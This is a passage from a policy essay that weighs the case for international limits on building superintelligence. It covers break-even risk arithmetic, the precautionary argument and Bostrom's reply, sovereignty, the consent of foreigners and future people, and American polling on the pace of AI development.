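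The third is that careful developers might obey while careless ones carried on in secret. Suppose that a careful company would have a 5% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it built it, and a careless one 30%. If a limit stopped the careful company but left a one-in-four chance that the careless one would build superintelligence, the risk of losing control would rise from 5% to 7.5%. The limit would reduce the risk only if it cut the careless company's chance of building superintelligence to below one in six.

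A pause could also make later progress more sudden. If algorithms kept improving at the rate the MIRI draft cites, developers could get about 240 times as much out of the same chips after a five-year halt in training. They would have had no chance to learn from the systems in between. The draft's ban on research would prevent this only if inspectors could enforce it.

The break-even test should include these dangers. If the limit in the example added a 1% chance of war and a 2% chance of permanent tyranny, each half as bad as the AI catastrophe, it would have to cut the risk of that catastrophe by 5.5 percentage points instead of 4. But racing can also lead to war and tyranny, so the test should count only the difference in these risks between racing and the limit. If the chance of war were 3% with racing and 1% with the limit, and tyranny were equally likely either way, the required cut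 would fall to 3 points.

### The precautionary argument

Some supporters of limits don't think a government should weigh the costs against the risk at all. They argue that when an action might end humanity and nobody can reliably estimate the odds, the people who want to take it should have to show that it is safe. Governments can write rules for ordinary technologies after accidents happen, but nobody could do so after human extinction. The 2025 statement on superintelligence follows the same reasoning and would prohibit development until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe.

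Bostrom replies that "the baseline is not safe". About 170,000 people die every day, and humanity faces other threats, such as engineered diseases, that superintelligence might help to prevent. A principle that forbids every action that could end in catastrophe would rule out both building superintelligence and imposing a ban that might lead to nuclear war. Choosing the option with the less terrible worst case doesn't help much either, because humanity could die out under both.

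This is a good reply to the absolute version of the argument, but a weaker version still holds because one mistake is easier to correct than the other. A government that bans superintelligence unnecessarily can lift the ban later. The people who died in the meantime would still be dead, but humanity would have another chance. Jones points out that many people consider a 10% chance of extinction worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, although each person's odds of dying are the same in both cases. One reason to agree with them is that if 10% of the population died, the survivors could rebuild.

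How much this should count depends on whether governments would lift the ban. Bostrom compares them to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but always decides to wait a little longer. Supporters of precaution therefore have a reason to prefer limits that expire unless governments renew them.

### Sovereignty as a cost or a constraint

A government could treat lost sovereignty as one more cost. If Americans valued control over their own AI rules at 0.2 points, twice the assumed cost of delay, the limit in the example would have to cut the risk by 6 points. A big enough danger would always outweigh a cost of this kind.

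Many people instead see sovereignty as a constraint that rules out certain means even when they would produce a better result. Most people think a surgeon may not kill a healthy patient and use the organs to save five others. Someone who sees sovereignty this way could likewise agree that bombing an outsider's data centre would make the world safer and still think it wrong.

The two views differ more about enforcement than about treaties, because states that freely agree to a cap only have to decide whether it is worth what they give up. Kratsios's argument for self-government is consistent with a cap that American legislators have approved, but not with a council that could tighten the cap without their consent.

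Few people would treat the constraint as absolute. If a project had a 50% chance of killing everyone within weeks, hardly anyone would defend a state's right to finish it. If the chance were 0.1%, most people would probably oppose an attack, even though the break-even test might justify one if extinction were given enough weight. The constraint therefore requires much stronger evidence of danger than the test does.

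### People who have no vote

Bostrom likens superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise be fatal. Consent is a problem for this comparison, because patients choose their own operations, whereas a country that built superintelligence would be deciding for everyone.

People abroad could reasonably reach a different answer from Americans. Someone in Brazil would face the same danger and delay but might not care whether the United States or China was ahead. For that person, the limit in the example would be worthwhile if it cut the risk by more than 1 point, while for an American it would have to cut the risk by more than 4. A 2-point cut would therefore justify the limit for the Brazilian but not for the American.

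States often impose small risks on foreigners, for example by flying airliners over their cities. People usually accept this because the risk is tiny, their own country does the same, and they benefit from air travel too. Superintelligence would meet these conditions less well, because very few countries could build it and the country that did might keep most of the advantages.

A limit would also affect people who never agreed to it. If a limit agreed by the United States and China delayed a cancer treatment by ten years, some Brazilian patients would die who might have preferred to accept the risk of faster AI development. Bostrom thinks that people who are old, sick or poor generally have more to gain from an early launch of superintelligence, and Jones expects people with low incomes to accept more risk in return for growth. Poorer countries therefore have grounds to demand a say in any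 decision to build or ban superintelligence.

Future people have no say in either. Extinction would prevent them from existing, and philosophers disagree about whether that would wrong them. Governments rarely consider the question. In another reply in the LessWrong discussion of Bostrom's paper, a commenter observes that voters and governments give little weight to people who may live thousands of years from now, and not much more to people in other countries.

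### What Americans tell pollsters

Polls show that most Americans want AI to develop more slowly, but many also want the United States to stay ahead of China. In a September 2026 survey by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a University of Chicago research organisation, 64% of respondents said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the speed was about right and 8% said it was too slow (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said it was too fast.

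In the same survey, eight in ten people said that keeping AI under human control should be a highly important goal for the government, according to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). Slightly under half said the same about competing with China. Respondents could rate both goals highly, so these answers don't show which they would give up.

CBS News and YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults in the same month and found stronger support for competition. Most people thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China, and very few wanted to stop development completely (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). They also wanted development to slow down. The United States can slow down and stay ahead only if China slows down too or the American lead is already large enough.

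When pollsters make people choose between caution and speed, most choose caution. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reported a December 2025 survey in which eight in ten registered voters preferred a careful approach that would manage potential risks, while two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. The question's wording didn't include the possibility that the United States might lose its lead by being careful.

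Some poll sponsors have their own position on AI policy. The AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that favours a more cautious approach to AI, offered voters a similar choice in June 2024. According to TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition*, 75% of both Democrats and Republicans preferred "a careful controlled approach" to moving "as fast as possible to be the first country to get extremely powerful AI". But the question described the careful approach as keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, which few people would oppose. The institute's January 2025 poll asked people to choose between banning more powerful AI and having no regulation. Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* reported that 48% chose the ban and 18% no regulation. This is weak evidence of support for a ban, because the question left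 out all the policies in between.

Polls on superintelligence also show support for restrictions. Roussel and colleagues cite a Future of Life Institute poll in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop it until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The institute campaigns for a prohibition, but a Reuters/Ipsos poll supported the result. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported in late October 2026 that over half of voters opposed letting companies build such systems. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans are concerned that AI could threaten human survival and 86% support independent safety standards for AI companies.

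These results count somewhat against Kratsios's appeal to self-government, because American citizens seem to want more caution than their government does. But none of these questions tested whether people would accept foreign inspectors, slower medical progress or a smaller lead over China in return for a binding agreement. The closest question was in the AI Policy Institute's 2024 poll. Half of voters wanted the United States to use its lead to stop any country from building powerful AI, by enforcing safety restrictions and strict testing, while 23% wanted it to build such AI as fast as possible and gain a decisive advantage over China. Under the first option, the United States would impose limits on other countries, which is easier to support than a treaty that lets other countries inspect American laboratories.
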